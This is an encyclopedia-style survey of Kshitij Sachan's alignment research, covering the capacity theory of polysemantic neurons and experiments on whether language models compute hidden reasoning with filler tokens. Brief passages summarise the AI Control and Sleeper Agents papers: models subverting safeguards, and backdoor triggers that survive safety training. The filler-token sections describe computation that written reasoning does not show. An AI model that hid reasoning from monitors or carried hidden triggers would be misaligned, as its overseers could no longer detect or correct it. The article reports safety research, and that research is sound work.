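# Kshitij Sachan's alignment research at Redwood Research and Anthropic

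## Sachan's career, papers and public comments

Kshitij Sachan is an AI alignment researcher who has worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab in Berkeley, California, and at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people supervising them. Sachan's public record is small. It consists mainly of a 2022 paper on why single neurons in a network respond to unrelated things, a 2023 forum post on whether language models benefit from meaningless extra text, and a 2024 paper on debates between language models before a less informed judge. He also co-authored two other papers and has commented on LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers often discuss their work.

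### Background concepts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is made of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. One common choice, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights of 0.5 and −3 that receives inputs of 2 and 1 gets a sum of −2 and outputs 0. With inputs of 8 and 1, the sum and the output are both 1. A network's abilities come from many neurons acting on one another's outputs.

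Developers usually start with random weights, run the network on examples and measure its error with a formula called the training loss. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) uses the squared difference between the network's output and the correct one, so an output of 3 where 5 was correct gives a loss of 4. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The result is a network that works, but no description of how it works. Interpretability research tries to supply that description, for instance by finding what in the input makes a particular neuron respond.

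A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. During training, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. To write, the model produces a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

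A language model often does better on hard problems if it writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer, because it reads back what it has already written. People can read this reasoning too, an advantage Sachan describes in his post *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023). Some researchers hope that supervisors could use it to catch a model whose decisions depend on things like the supervisors' political leanings or whether anyone will look closely at the output. This is less likely to work if part of the benefit comes from something other than the written reasoning.

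Training a language model to predict text is not enough to make it a good assistant, so developers commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF assumes that people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) start from the worry that this will stop being true as models overtake human experts. Methods that let weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger AI systems are called scalable oversight, and debate is one proposed method.

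### Redwood Research and Anthropic

Redwood Research began in 2021. That October it had ten people on staff and described its field as applied alignment research, by which it meant taking existing ideas for aligning AI systems and trying to make them work in practice. Redwood estimated very roughly that about 100 people were then doing alignment research out of concern that AI might cause human extinction or a disaster on that scale. Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's three leaders at the time, later became Sachan's co-author.

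In Redwood's first project, the staff wanted to change a language model trained to continue fiction so that it would never continue a story with someone getting hurt. They wanted a baseline for more advanced techniques and practice with the details those techniques would share, but they did not expect the procedure to carry over directly to much more capable systems. The work grew to involve a dozen researchers and 4,300 pieces of fan fiction about a teenage spy, according to *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

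Redwood used adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it on those inputs. It later reported that it had fallen well short of its aim. In about 40 minutes, one of Redwood's leaders constructed a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier, which scored text for injuries, put the probability of an injury at 0.10%. The staff did not think this proved that the approach could not work, since poor choices in their training process might explain the result.

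Sachan's signed work at Redwood was on other topics. The 2022 paper on neurons gives Redwood as his affiliation, and in the 2023 post he states that he did that work there too and that the views are his own. By 2024 he also had a position at Anthropic. Khan and colleagues list him under both organisations but give no dates, so he may have moved during the project or held both positions at once.

Sachan's position at Anthropic is well documented for 2024 but less so afterward. His LessWrong profile still lists Redwood as his affiliation, which may only mean that he has not updated it. His entry in LLMpeople, a web directory of AI researchers, was last reviewed on 13 March 2026 and describes him as a research scientist at Anthropic. That fits the 2024 affiliation, but a directory entry is weaker evidence than an affiliation line on a paper he co-authored. He was probably still at Anthropic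 in early 2026.

### Papers and stated contributions

Sachan's role varies a good deal between works. His largest documented role in a joint paper is in the one with Adam Scherlis, which presents a theory of how a network with too few neurons divides its limited capacity among the things it has to represent. The paper lists what each of its five authors did. Sachan alone ran the numerical calculations. With Adam Jermyn and Shlegeris, he developed the framework that treats the division as an optimisation problem, and with Scherlis and Shlegeris, he developed the simplified network used to test it. He also helped solve that network's equations and write the paper. Scherlis worked out the geometry, and Joe Benton proved that networks with the required properties exist.

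Sachan wrote the filler-token post alone, but he credits three Redwood colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and Jenny Nitishinskaya, with running some of the initial experiments. The idea came from Tamera Lanham, who had run similar tests on Claude and found no benefit. Sachan also found mostly no benefit, except with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. He called the results "not very polished" and said he had held on to them for some time before deciding it was better to publish them. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites the post as evidence that commercial models of the time did not benefit from filler tokens, and the December 2025 post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that many newer models do.

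His credited role in the debate paper is narrower. According to its statement of contributions, he "developed infrastructure", presumably the software for running debates and collecting judgements. Akbir Khan led the project and worked on every part of it, John Hughes ran the experiments with model judges and led the infrastructure work, and Dan Valentine ran the experiments with human judges. In the study, debate helped less informed judges pick correct answers. Sachan contributed engineering to this work and is not credited with designing the study.

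The two remaining papers concern models that work against their developers. In *AI Control* (December 2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Sachan and Roger studied how developers could keep a model's work safe even if the model were trying to subvert their safeguards. Redwood Research now lists this line of research among its main focus areas.

*Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Evan Hubinger and many co-authors, including Sachan, describes models that the researchers deliberately trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared in the input. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Khan and colleagues cite the paper when discussing the limits of their own result, because RLHF had inclined the models in their debates towards honesty and debate might work less well with deceptive models.

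| Work | Date | Kind of evidence | Sachan's stated part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherlis and colleagues | 2022 | Mathematical theory with a toy model | Numerical calculations; shared in the framework, the model, its solution and the writing |
| *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* | 2023 | Prompting experiments on commercial models | Sole author |
| *AI Control* | December 2023 | Experiments with language models | Third of four authors |
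| *Sleeper Agents* | January 2024 | Training experiments with language models | Co-author |
| Khan and colleagues | 2024 | Experiment with human and model judges | "Developed infrastructure" |

### Comments on LessWrong

Most of Sachan's comments are technical, and several answer readers of the filler-token post. In another thread he discussed a lie detector for language models. The detector puts a fixed set of follow-up questions to a model that may have just lied, then feeds the answers into logistic regression, a standard method for sorting cases into two classes. Sachan noted that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answers "no" to all of these questions by default, apart from some deliberately nonsensical ones. He took this as a sign that a model that has just lied inverts its normal answer, which would make it much less surprising that nonsensical questions also worked. He acknowledged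 that there might be too little data to support the claim for other models. He also predicted that more questions probing for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, would probably work well too.

A shorter comment summarises a way to test oversight methods. A method that catches failures in trials may miss them in real use, where nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can count the misses. The suggestion is to choose a substitute failure that researchers can verify, then search for its worst cases on the kind of input that matters. Researchers then don't have to hope that the trial results will generalise, though it remains unclear how closely the substitute resembles the failure that people are worried about.

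One comment touches on politics. On 11 December 2023, Aidan O'Gara argued in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* that safety researchers should put more effort into adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep refusing harmful requests that are worded to get past its training. O'Gara's main concern was that people might use AI to make biological weapons. Another commenter doubted that misuse through an API, the interface through which customers send requests to a company's model, was the best problem for many people to work on. The commenter reasoned that cyberattacks and mass persuasion would take a huge number of requests, so society would probably notice and restrict access before the damage became extreme. The commenter added that developers could leave dangerous biology material out of the training data.

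Sachan replied that this left out policy, which he thought was "one of if not the most impactful reason to care about misuse". He thought government regulation was very important in the long term to stop people from deploying dangerous models publicly, and wrote that the only way to get it is by "demonstrating that models are actually scary".

The response in the thread agreed that evaluations that reveal dangerous capabilities are highly relevant if the purpose is to move governments, but added that building countermeasures against misuse does not particularly help with that. This qualification applies to O'Gara's proposal, which was about countermeasures. In his two-sentence comment, Sachan gives no argument for the strong claim that demonstration is the only route to regulation, and he does not describe the rules he would want.

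## A theory of why single neurons respond to unrelated features

Many neurons in neural networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent. Polysemantic neurons complicate the simplest way to interpret a network, which is to go through its neurons one at a time and write down what each responds to. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) repeats a 2017 example of a neuron in an image model that responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Such neurons seem to be common in language models too. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity, according to the forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron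 polysemanticity*. Some of the failures may be due to GPT-4's explanations rather than to the neurons.

In an October 2022 paper, last revised in March 2025, Scherlis and colleagues work out when sharing neurons between features lowers a very small network's training loss.

### Storing features and computing with them

The starting point was *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study published by Anthropic a month earlier. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data, so that they knew the features in advance. Each input was a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature was absent (zero) with some fixed probability, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into fewer numbers and then recover the original. Each feature has an embedding vector, whose entries give how much the feature adds to each of the compressed numbers.

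One of these networks had five features of differing importance and only two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important as perpendicular arrows and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Superposition means storing features as arrows that are not perpendicular, typically because there are more features than dimensions.

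Two features stored as opposite arrows interfere only when both are present, so the error is small if they are rare. Suppose that feature A adds its value to a single stored number and feature B subtracts its value. If A is 0.7 and B is absent, the stored number is 0.7. A ReLU applied to that number recovers A, and a ReLU applied to its negative gives 0 for B. But if both features are 0.7, they cancel, and the network outputs zero for both. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected squared error for features that are either 0 or 1. If each is present with probability *p*, storing both gives an error of 2*p*², while storing only one gives an error of *p*. At *p* = 0.1, the errors are 0.02 and 0.1.

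Sachan, then a research intern at Redwood, independently reproduced many of the plots in the Anthropic paper by Elhage and colleagues. In a comment published with the paper, he reported that the conditions for sharing looked quite different with different activation functions, the fixed functions that neurons apply to their summed inputs.

Redwood's own toy model has a different task. Anthropic's network only has to store features and get them back, whereas Redwood's has to compute something from them. It receives the features *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and should output a single number, the sum of their squares weighted by importance:

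*y* = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ²

Here *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. This calculation would be easy with one neuron per feature, because each neuron could be monosemantic, responding to one feature and squaring it. The question is how well a smaller number of polysemantic neurons can approximate it.

The distinction matters because a network can store many more features than it can compute. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of sparse features that a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width. For some families of simple logical tasks, the number of outputs that a network can compute grows slightly more slowly than the square of its width, if the network has fixed depth and precision and must be able to perform any task in the family.

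### Capacity as a budget

The capacity of a feature is the fraction of one embedding dimension that it takes up. If **w**ᵢ is the embedding vector of feature *i*, its capacity is

*C*ᵢ = (**w**ᵢ · **w**ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives zero for perpendicular vectors. The sum runs over all features, including *i* itself, so a feature perpendicular to every other one has a capacity of 1. Two opposite vectors of length 1 in one dimension each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. A dropped feature has a zero vector, and its capacity is defined as 0.

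Capacity is the same quantity that Elhage and colleagues had called dimensionality. In experiments, they had noticed that the values seemed to add up to the number of dimensions when features were packed efficiently. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, which allowed them to treat capacity as a fixed amount to be divided among features.

Training should then divide the budget to minimize the loss. A feature's marginal benefit is the rate at which the loss falls as the feature gets more capacity. Suppose two features each have half a dimension, with marginal benefits of 5 and 3. Moving 0.01 of a dimension from the second to the first would lower the loss by about 0.02, so the original division was not optimal. At the optimum, all partly represented features must have the same marginal benefit. A feature stays at 0 if its marginal benefit there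 is below this common rate, and it stays at 1, the most capacity it can take up, if its marginal benefit there is above the rate.

Whether features share capacity depends on how the marginal benefit changes as a feature gets more of it. If the marginal benefit falls, the remaining capacity is soon better spent on a second feature. If it rises, extra capacity is better spent on whichever feature is already ahead, so the best division is all or nothing. The argument holds for any formula for capacity, provided that extra capacity never increases the loss and that some arrangement of embedding vectors exists for every permitted division of the budget.

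### Why rare features share

In Redwood's model, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and squares the result, and the network sums the neurons' outputs along with a constant. A neuron with a weight of 1 on each of two features computes

(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *x*₁² + *x*₂² + 2*x*₁*x*₂

The two squares belong in the answer, but the product doesn't. Scherlis and colleagues assume that the features are independent, and they rescale them to have mean 0 and variance 1. The average loss, with the best constant, then splits into two parts:

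loss = (*k* − 1) Σᵢ (‖**w**ᵢ‖² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)²

The first part measures how badly the network captures the true correlations between the output and each squared feature. It is zero when every embedding vector's squared length equals its feature's importance. The second part comes from unwanted products such as *x*₁*x*₂, which the paper calls "hallucinated correlations".

The number *k* is the kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. With this scaling, it is the average fourth power of a feature's value. It rises as a feature becomes rarer, because the same variance must come from fewer but larger values. If a feature is present with probability *p* and its values, when present, are uniformly distributed around zero, *k* is 1.8/*p*, which is 1.8 for a feature that is always present and 9 for one present a fifth of the time. A high *k* puts more weight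 on the true correlations, so the network can lower its loss by representing more features and accepting some hallucinated ones.

The smallest case has two features of importance 1 and one neuron. Dropping one feature gives a loss of *k* − 1, while the best equal sharing gives a loss of 4(*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1). The two losses are equal at *k* = 3. Sharing is better at *k* = 9, where its loss is 3.2 rather than 8, but dropping a feature is better at *k* = 1.8, where the loss is 0.8 rather than about 1.14.

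The threshold of 3 holds generally in this model. Once each embedding vector has its best length, the marginal benefit of capacity for feature *i* is

2 × [(*k* − 1)*v*ᵢ / ((*k* − 3)*C*ᵢ + 2)]²

Capacity appears only in the denominator, multiplied by *k* − 3. For a feature with *k* = 9 and an importance of 1, the benefit of adding capacity falls from 32 to 2 as its capacity grows from zero to a full dimension. With *k* = 1.8 the benefit rises from 0.32 to 2, and with *k* = 3 it stays at 2. Features therefore share dimensions only when *k* is above 3, which for these evenly spread features means they are present less than 60% of the time. When *k* is 3 or below, the network can do no better than give whole dimensions to the most important features and drop the rest.

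Take six features, three dimensions and *k* = 9. Five features have an importance of 1, and the importance of the sixth varies:

| Importance of the sixth feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

The sixth feature gets no capacity when its importance is below 0.36 and a full dimension when it is above 1.82. At 1.5, all six features have a marginal benefit of about 6, although their capacities differ. If *k* were below 3, the sixth feature would jump from no capacity to a full dimension as its importance passed 1, and no features would share dimensions.

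### Simulations and geometry

The algebra covers only neurons that square their inputs. To test whether the pattern held more widely, Scherlis and colleagues trained small networks with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU (a smoothed ReLU) neurons, changing the function in the target calculation to match. With all three, as a feature's importance grew, a common feature went abruptly from ignored to fully represented, while a rare one passed through a range of intermediate levels at which it shared capacity with other features.

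They ran the same comparison on Anthropic's storage model and found more sharing there. Under many conditions, a feature's capacity stayed near 1/2, as it would in a pair of opposite vectors. With six features in three dimensions, features still shared when one was orders of magnitude more important than the others, which did not happen in Redwood's model. The theory therefore broadly held in these networks, but the amount of sharing depended heavily on the task and the architecture.

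The paper also describes every embedding that uses the whole budget. In these embeddings, the features fall into blocks, and the vectors in one block are perpendicular to those in every other. Within a block, the vectors spread evenly over all the block's dimensions, and the squared length of each is proportional to its capacity. The capacities in a block add up to a whole number of dimensions. Anthropic's pentagon is a block of five features in two dimensions, each with a capacity of 2/5. In the table above, all six features form one block when the sixth has an importance of 1.5. When its importance is 2, the sixth forms its own block and the other five share the remaining two dimensions.

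Anthropic's model tends to form many small blocks, while the sharing features in Redwood's quadratic model form a single large one. Block size would matter to someone trying to interpret the network, who could choose directions that each mix only a few features if the blocks were small. In a large block, every direction may mix many. "Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" suggests that the choice of architecture might give developers some control over block size.

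### Other causes of polysemanticity

A neuron can respond to unrelated features even when there are enough dimensions for all of them. Two features can have perpendicular embedding vectors that lie at 45 degrees to the directions of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though each feature has a full dimension. Scherlis and colleagues mention this cause and set it aside, but it limits what their quadratic model can explain. That model's output depends only on the length of the compressed vector, which rotation does not change, so training does not push a fully represented feature to line up with a neuron. The theory predicts which features will share dimensions, but predicting how single neurons behave requires a further assumption. ReLU neurons do favour some directions over others, although Elhage and colleagues note that this does not guarantee that features will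 line up with neurons.

Chance is another possible cause. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that polysemantic neurons can appear even when there are enough neurons for every feature. With random starting weights, one neuron may happen to be the best match for both dogs and aeroplanes. Training strengthens whatever match is already strongest, so the neuron can end up representing both.

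Their forum post *Incidental polysemanticity* describes a storage model like Anthropic's, trained with a penalty that pushed each feature towards a single neuron. They predicted about *n*²/4*m* polysemantic neurons for *n* features and *m* neurons, and the experiments roughly agreed. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons out of 256, and still 4 out of 4,096. Having as many neurons as features would remove the pressure to share, but some neurons would still become polysemantic by accident. They suggest splitting a polysemantic neuron into two slightly different copies and training further, in the hope that each copy takes one feature.

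One reader objected that the training data never contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron didn't hurt the network's performance, and predicted that accidental sharing would largely disappear if features appeared together often enough. The authors agreed that the result depends on features not appearing together, but thought this assumption fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely do. They had not yet tested how often features would have to appear together for accidental sharing to disappear.

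There are other possible explanations. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists features that a network represents as something other than directions, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) includes the possibility that networks spread one feature redundantly over several neurons. These explanations can all be true at once. As of September 2026, according to Shi and colleagues, researchers had not measured how much each contributes in a trained model. The capacity theory shows that scarcity is enough to produce sharing, but the evidence does not establish that it is the main cause in large language models.

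### Applying the theory to large models

The authors were unsure how useful the work was, and for Redwood it was more of a side project than core research. They suspected that capacity captured something important about how real networks train, but that large models would be much messier. The toy model had already been somewhat useful to them in practice as a test case for interpretability methods that must handle polysemantic neurons.

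A reader asked how to check the theory on a large network. The answer was that the method should work one layer at a time if the features are known. In a toy model each feature is one coordinate of the input, but in a language model it is much less clear what the right features are. The reader proposed searching automatically for the directions with the most troublesome marginal benefits. The reply was encouraging, with the caveat that the search might find a mixture of features that uses capacity better than any real feature does. This is a serious problem for the theory because every quantity in it, from importance to kurtosis, is defined for a particular feature.

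Researchers now have tools for estimating features, but these do not fully solve the problem. A popular one is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's internal activity using a few directions at a time from a large set. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the directions are the model's own features.

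The autoencoders can also become polysemantic. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes this to features that often occur together. This is nearly the reverse of the toy models, where sharing does little harm because features rarely occur together. A mixed direction may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the network.

A neuron that seems to respond to several unrelated features may also be detecting a single feature that the researcher did not think of. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" meaning either a lender or a riverside may only be detecting the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared the overlap in neuron activity for the same word with different meanings and for different words with the same meaning. The same word consistently produced more overlap in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters.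 Between 18% and 36% of the features that sparse autoencoders found also blended word senses.

There is some indirect evidence that superposition matters in large models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a toy model in which strong superposition makes the loss fall in inverse proportion to the network's width, an exponent of 1. In open-weight language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. But as Shi and colleagues point out, this analysis treated each token as a feature and examined only the part of the model that produces the output, so it does not show what happens in the intermediate layers.

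Another reader asked whether training could be changed so that returns to capacity did not fall, which ought to make neurons monosemantic. Sachan called this a key question but said it was not obvious what to change, because the team had no general way to define capacity across architectures and loss functions. He suspected a fundamental link between rare features and falling returns. He thought changing a language model's architecture might reduce polysemanticity, though it might also worsen performance. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* finds that, at least in toy models, researchers can adjust the degree of superposition through weight decay, a standard training setting that controls the size of the weights.

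Later experiments raise doubts about how far the quadratic model's result extends to other computations. Shi and colleagues describe a network that Braun and colleagues (2025) trained to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features using only 50 neurons. It did better than handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, which suggested computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the training target mixed the features slightly, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) used a target without mixing and found that a network trained on squared error computed ReLU for half the features and ignored the others. Features did share neurons when large errors were penalised more heavily, for example by using the fourth power of the error. In Redwood's model, features share neurons under squared error,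 but the model adds everything into one output. A kurtosis above 3 may therefore not be enough to produce sharing in a network that has to keep its outputs separate.

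## Whether language models can use meaningless tokens to compute

A chain of thought may help a language model because the model uses the steps it has written, but also because any text before the answer gives it more tokens to process. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan tried to separate these two effects by replacing the reasoning with filler tokens unrelated to the question, such as "a b c d e". If filler alone improved the answers, some of the benefit of a chain of thought might come from computation that the written reasoning doesn't show.

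### Parallel and serial computation

Filler tokens might help because they give a language model more computation. Most language models are transformers, which pass every token through the same stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token position use what the layer below computed at earlier positions. The extra computation happens in parallel, so a chain of dependent steps still can't run through more layers than the model has.

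Written reasoning gets around this limit. The model chooses each token after a full pass through its layers, and that token becomes input to the next pass. A model with 100 layers makes eleven passes to write ten tokens of reasoning and a one-token answer, so a chain of dependent steps can run through up to 1,100 layers, although each token carries only a little information forward. With ten filler tokens the maximum stays at 100, because a predetermined token, such as the "6" after "5" when counting, carries no result from one pass to the next. The forum post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* compares filler to making the layers bigger and a chain of thought to adding layers.

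Sachan's example of a task that could benefit from filler tokens was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, such as 128 and 352 in one of his prompts. Euclid's method divides 352 by 128, which leaves 96, then 128 by 96, which leaves 32, then 96 by 32, which leaves 0, so the answer is 32. Each step after the first needs the remainder from the step before. With enough filler, a model could use a cruder method, testing a different possible divisor at each filler position at the same time and picking the largest that divides both numbers. For 128 and 352, 128 positions would be enough to test every candidate.

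Most of the other tasks he tried seemed to require sequential steps, so it was harder to see how filler would help. He guessed that a model might do addition inaccurately, and that filler would let it repeat the sum at several positions and average out some of the error. He offered this guess mainly to show how unintuitive a benefit across many tasks would be.

### The 2023 experiments

Each prompt contained three worked examples with filler between the question and the answer, followed by a new question. The model had to write the filler itself before answering, either by counting or by reciting the start of the alphabet. Sachan also tried repeated dots and stock phrases such as "Certainly, I can assist you with that", but dropped them after poor early results.

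The first experiment used four kinds of mathematics problem:

- word problems from GSM8K, a standard test set at about middle-school level
- the next term in a quadratic sequence
- the greatest common divisor of two numbers
- sums of 10 to 15 numbers between −30 and 30

GPT-4 attempted all four kinds, while GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 attempted some of them. Filler did not help GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, and both often made mistakes in the filler itself, for example by skipping a number when counting to 20.

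GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose by about 10 percentage points with filler. The gain was statistically significant, and Sachan found a similar gain with a slightly different prompt. Filler did not help with quadratic sequences, and the results for greatest common divisors were noisy, with no obvious trend. The addition results were also noisy, but he counted them as a weak improvement.

For the second experiment, Sachan ran the GPT-3 family on thirteen tasks from Big Bench Hard, a varied collection of problems that often need several steps of reasoning. OpenAI's interface reported probabilities for these older models, so he could measure the probability each one assigned to the correct answer, which he expected to be less noisy than accuracy. He also hoped to see whether any benefit from the meaningless tokens grew with model size, but no model in the family benefited.

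Sachan wrote that choosing Big Bench Hard was "likely a mistake", because its tasks depend on serial steps and leave little to compute in parallel. He had little reason to expect filler tokens to help on such tasks, so the GPT-3 result is weak evidence about whether they help in general.

The GPT-4 result doesn't fit the parallel explanation well either. GPT-4 improved clearly on word problems, which Sachan had classed as serial, but not on greatest common divisors, his example of a parallel task. Another researcher, Oam Patel, had trained a toy transformer to find greatest common divisors and saw a significant improvement from filler, but Sachan was unsure how replicable this was.

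### Explanations for the GPT-4 result

One reader thought that meaningless text should never help, and suggested two other explanations for GPT-4's improvement. The first was that RLHF had made the model worse at mathematics, and the odd-looking filler moved it away from the behavior it had learned in that training. Another reader pointed out that GPT-4's score on a calculus exam had dropped by 9 percentage points after RLHF.

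Sachan replied that neither GPT-3.5 nor Claude showed the effect, though GPT-3.5 had also gone through RLHF and Claude through a similar process using AI feedback. He agreed that filler was unusual input, but it wasn't obvious to him why this would bring back the model's earlier behaviour. The reader rejected the comparison with Claude because it seemed much less distorted by its training. Claude could write a poem that didn't rhyme, while ChatGPT kept rhyming even after a correction.

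The reader also suggested that strange input might send a problem to stronger sub-networks within GPT-4. The reader believed that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its sub-networks for each token. Sachan said he would be "pretty surprised" if training had routed ordinary mathematics problems so badly that unusual text could produce a 10-point gain. Neither could look inside GPT-4, and the thread did not settle the question.

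It was also possible that GPT-4 was just large enough to have learned to use filler, though Claude was not far behind GPT-4 and showed no benefit. Still, a model might acquire the ability without special training. As Sachan noted in another reply, ordinary training already pushes a model to compute things at each position that help it predict later tokens as well as the next one.

He also explained that filler has to come after the question, because a transformer's computation at each position can't use tokens that come after it. Consistent with this, later experiments in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found no benefit from filler placed before the question.

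### Newer models

The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest. They matched those of *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham and colleagues replaced commercial models' reasoning with dots and found no benefit. The following year, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* showed that small transformers could learn to use filler tokens to find three numbers that sum to zero among up to 364 possible triplets. The model spread the checks over the filler positions. But the researchers had to supply carefully designed training examples and extra information about position, and the model learned to do this for only one problem.

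Large models pick up some ability to use filler without this help. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped with Sachan's early experiments, tested this in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. He gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and made them answer without a chain of thought. Counting from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer raised the accuracy of Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, from 45% to 51%. On randomly generated arithmetic, counting to 100 raised its accuracy from 47% to 59%. On the competition problems, dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting.

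A reader asked whether the model was simply responding to the wording of the prompt, which told it that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt tested this on the competition problems:

| Prompt given to Opus 4.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space to process the problem | 51.1% |
| Filler, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
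| Filler with no explanation | 50.4% |
| A promise of filler, but no filler | 45.8% |

The wording hardly mattered, at least for this model. Repeating the problem five times also raised accuracy to 51%, and repetition generally helped weaker models more than filler did.

The benefit varied a good deal between models and tasks. GPT-5.1 did not gain from filler on either set of problems. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 53% on the competition problems but fell from 53% to 32% on arithmetic. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, going from 16.6% to 16.9% on the competition problems and from 10.5% to 10.3% on arithmetic. This makes it harder to attribute GPT-4's 2023 gain on GSM8K to a general ability to use filler, but it doesn't show that Sachan's result was a fluke, because the problems and prompts were different.

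A comment on *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* explains how filler can improve results in mathematics, which Greenblatt considers especially serial, even though it adds only parallel computation. A single step in a calculation may take a model several layers. If the model can spread the work of that step over many filler positions, it may finish in fewer layers and have more left for later steps, though filler doesn't raise the maximum depth. A model can also work out the second step for every possible result of the first, then keep only the answer that matches the actual result.

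It is therefore hard to predict which tasks filler will help with. Another commenter had found that dots did not help models answer when Obama's wife was born, which requires first identifying her. But in later experiments by Greenblatt, which Brauer and colleagues describe, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three such steps from 18% to 34%.

### Decoding the hidden computation

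To learn what models do with filler, Brauer and colleagues examined DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with publicly available weights. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died. On small systems of equations, its accuracy rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's rose from 18% to 36%. Filler made of counting, dots or the alphabet gave similar gains, while scrambled sequences did worse.

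They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state partway through its layers into a token, as though the model had to answer at that point. One question was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, 74 + 6. On questions like this, the first number tended to appear early in the filler and the second later. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

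Without filler, the intermediate values in the equations appeared one after another through the model's layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This fits Sachan's account of filler as extra width, although the comparison was visual and covered only one task.

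The researchers tested whether the model relied on this information by taking the internal states stored at the filler positions for one question and inserting them into the run for another. For both questions, the model had to add the same number, but to different facts. With 100 dots, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second. The model gave the first question's answer in 13% of cases.

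A reader of Sachan's post had proposed a similar test in 2023. Someone replied that the result would be ambiguous, because a model might copy details of the question into the filler positions and solve it there without doing any extra computation. The later experiments largely address this concern, because the decoded values include numbers that appear nowhere in the question, and the model answers more questions correctly with filler than without it.

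The researchers then tried to recover the hidden values without using the right answers. They gave another language model the 50 tokens that stood out most across the filler positions, but not the question or the answer, and asked it what numbers or concepts the first model had been working on. Its top two guesses included the hidden values in 82–94% of cases. Someone with access to a model's internal states can therefore sometimes follow reasoning that doesn't appear in its text.

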